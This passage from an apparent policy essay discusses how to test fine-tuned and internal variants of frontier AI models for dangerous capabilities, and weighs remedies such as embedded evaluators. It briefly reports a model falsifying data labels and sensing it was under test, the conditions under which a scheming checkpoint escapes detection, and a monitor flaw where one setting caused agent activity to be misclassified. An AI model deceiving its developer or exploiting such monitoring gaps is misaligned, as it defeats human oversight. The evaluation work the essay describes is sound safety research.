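The middle row is less safe than it looks, because *s* is only an estimate. If the test had 100 questions, a score of 65% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the release's true score could plausibly be 75, in which case a variant could reach 85. Weak elicitation can also make *s* too low, and adding questions won't correct that. If better prompting or tools would have raised the release's score by 5 points, those points should also be added to the left side of the rule.

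Gains can also accumulate. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model three times and each round adds 5 points to its score. Comparing each version with the one before would show only a small change, but the last version would score 15 points above the model the company tested. The company should therefore compare each version with the last model it fully tested.

A developer has to apply the rule separately to each skill, because a variant can pass in cybersecurity and fail in biology. If the parent is already above the High threshold, *T* becomes the Critical threshold.

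The hardest number to find is *g*, the upper limit on what any variant of a given kind could gain. The published results for OpenAI's specialized variants range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 13.55 across variants and tests. Someone who tested Rosalind only on virology would have concluded that the extra training added nothing and missed the 9-point gain in laboratory troubleshooting. These results also cover only particular variants, so they don't establish the upper limit. A developer can estimate *g* from similar variants or by deliberately fine-tuning the release on the skill, but both methods involve testing a variant.

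### Objections to testing everything

The most obvious objection is that testing takes time and money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026), and testers often share a single connection with strict usage limits. Harder tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that one new hacking test would require buying information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

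Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Splitting those three days among several variants would have made the results even weaker.

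But most variants don't need a full assessment. The developer can run a short screening test itself, without an outsider's usage limits, and compare the variant's answers with the parent's. Using the paired standard error from the comparison of Rosalind and GPT-5.5, a gain of *d* reaches two standard errors when the number of questions is:

*n* = 4(*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

*D* is again the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If *D* is 35%, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 140 questions, and detecting a 5-point gain takes about 560. A careful developer would use more, because with these numbers a true gain of that size would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Screening therefore needs few questions when the parent is far below the threshold and only a large gain matters. The developer can save the expensive tests for variants of models that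 are already close to it.

A second difficulty is that one training run can produce a great many checkpoints. Most are never used, so testers can focus on the ones that staff or customers will use. Capabilities also tend to grow during training, so a late checkpoint is a reasonable stand-in for earlier ones from the same run. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in about a week, so even outsiders can feasibly test more than one version.

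The case for testing many checkpoints is stronger when the concern is scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo Research argues that a scheming checkpoint escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and its reasoning is also obscured. An early checkpoint might not meet both conditions even if the final version does. This argument is about bad behavior, so it doesn't mean that developers need to repeat every biology test throughout training.

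The most serious objection is that testing could create a version trained to be as good as possible at weapons work, which would be dangerous if someone stole it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the training data and the methods for getting around safeguards could help attackers if they leaked, and that an evaluator could misuse the model.

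Testers can reduce this danger by training on harmless tasks close to the dangerous ones, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. They can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, with accounts that expire automatically. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason to do this training rarely and with strong security. But the objection applies only to models that a company builds for testing, since a biology variant it has already made for its own scientists exists whether or not anyone tests it.

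A specialized variant can matter even if a newer general model soon overtakes it, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have overtaken Rosalind-5.5 in about three months. If the newer model is better at the skill and still below the threshold, the older variant was probably below it too. But if the newer model is above the threshold, its score doesn't show whether the variant was already above it while people were using it. The developer can also specialize the newer model, which starts closer to the next threshold.

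### What the proposed remedies would catch

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each of five remedies would reveal a dangerous increase in the four test cases.

| Remedy | Case A: biology variant for vetted customers | Case B: refusal-free variant | Case C: large internal research model | Case D: small internal biology fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only what changed | Yes, in biology | Only if lost refusals count as a change | Unreliable | Yes, if the team has to run the test |
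| Testing the strongest variant in each field | Yes | Yes, if it is the strongest | Yes, in fields where it leads | Yes, directly or through a stronger variant |
| Fine-tuning the release for the test | Probably | Yes, if the training removes refusals | Poor guide | Probably |
| Disclosing internal models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if the disclosure is accurate | Unlikely |
| Placing evaluators inside the company | Unlikely | Perhaps its access controls | Mainly its behavior | Only by chance |

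**Testing only what changed** takes the least work. OpenAI did this for Rosalind, and Google's policy includes a similar check after further training. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access, in which outside evaluators can only query the model, might be enough for a minor update. For Case D, a short biology test would probably do. But someone has to decide in advance which abilities the training could have affected. OpenAI trained its research prototype for persistence and collaboration between agents, and evaluators working from a list of those changes might not have thought to check its hacking ability.

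**Testing the strongest variant in each field** would let a low score for that variant stand in for tests of the weaker ones. This extends Steven Adler's argument in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the most capable internal models at four companies but not the strongest in each field. No company seems to have agreed to provide those variants for testing. A company would first need to list its variants and run short tests to find out which were strongest.

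**Fine-tuning the release for the test** was Adler's main proposal, and it is the most direct way to estimate *g*. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed letting outside evaluators do it too, because fine-tuning on their own data would let them set a more reliable upper limit on a model's capability. They consider this especially valuable for models that users can modify, and the same reasoning applies to models that a developer's own staff can modify. If expert testers try hard and add only a few points, a dozen researchers who train the model on laboratory records for a few days will probably not add more.

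This kind of testing takes time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about a week. OpenAI did this kind of testing for gpt-oss, but no leading developer now seems committed to doing it for models whose weights stay private.

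**Disclosing internal models** would help outsiders learn which models there are to test. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies explain whether their internal models are fine-tuned or distilled versions of public ones, and how their capabilities differ. Companies would report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They could limit sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

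The proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining a lab's core infrastructure. That would include Case C if staff used it for this work, but probably not Case D, because planning biology experiments isn't a privileged task. The two benchmarks the proposal recommends, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, test AI research and programming, so they could also miss a gain in biology.

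Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They expect most of the effort to come at the start, when a company must compile an inventory of its internal models. That inventory may be the most useful part of the proposal for variants, especially if the company extends it beyond privileged tasks. No company appears to have adopted the whole proposal, although Anthropic has published some of this information about Model 2.

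**Placing evaluators inside the company** has the most support from developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitors shows why this access matters. Among other flaws, METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company to misclassify its agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

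The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded assessments, and those of xAI and Microsoft have signaled general support. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive this access, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI began a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

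OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to study Case C. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. This argument is persuasive for a prototype with no planned release. But OpenAI's pilot focuses on alignment and safeguards, and the minimum scope that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend is similar. Neither includes measuring whether a variant has become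 more useful for building weapons.

An embedded evaluator might still hear about a biology fine-tune like Case D in conversation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues treat such accidental discoveries as a risk to trade secrets and suggest keeping evaluators away from work unrelated to their assessment. This understandable precaution would make Case D even harder to find. SecureBio's work with Anthropic may be the best opportunity to close this gap, if SecureBio's access extends to specialized internal models.
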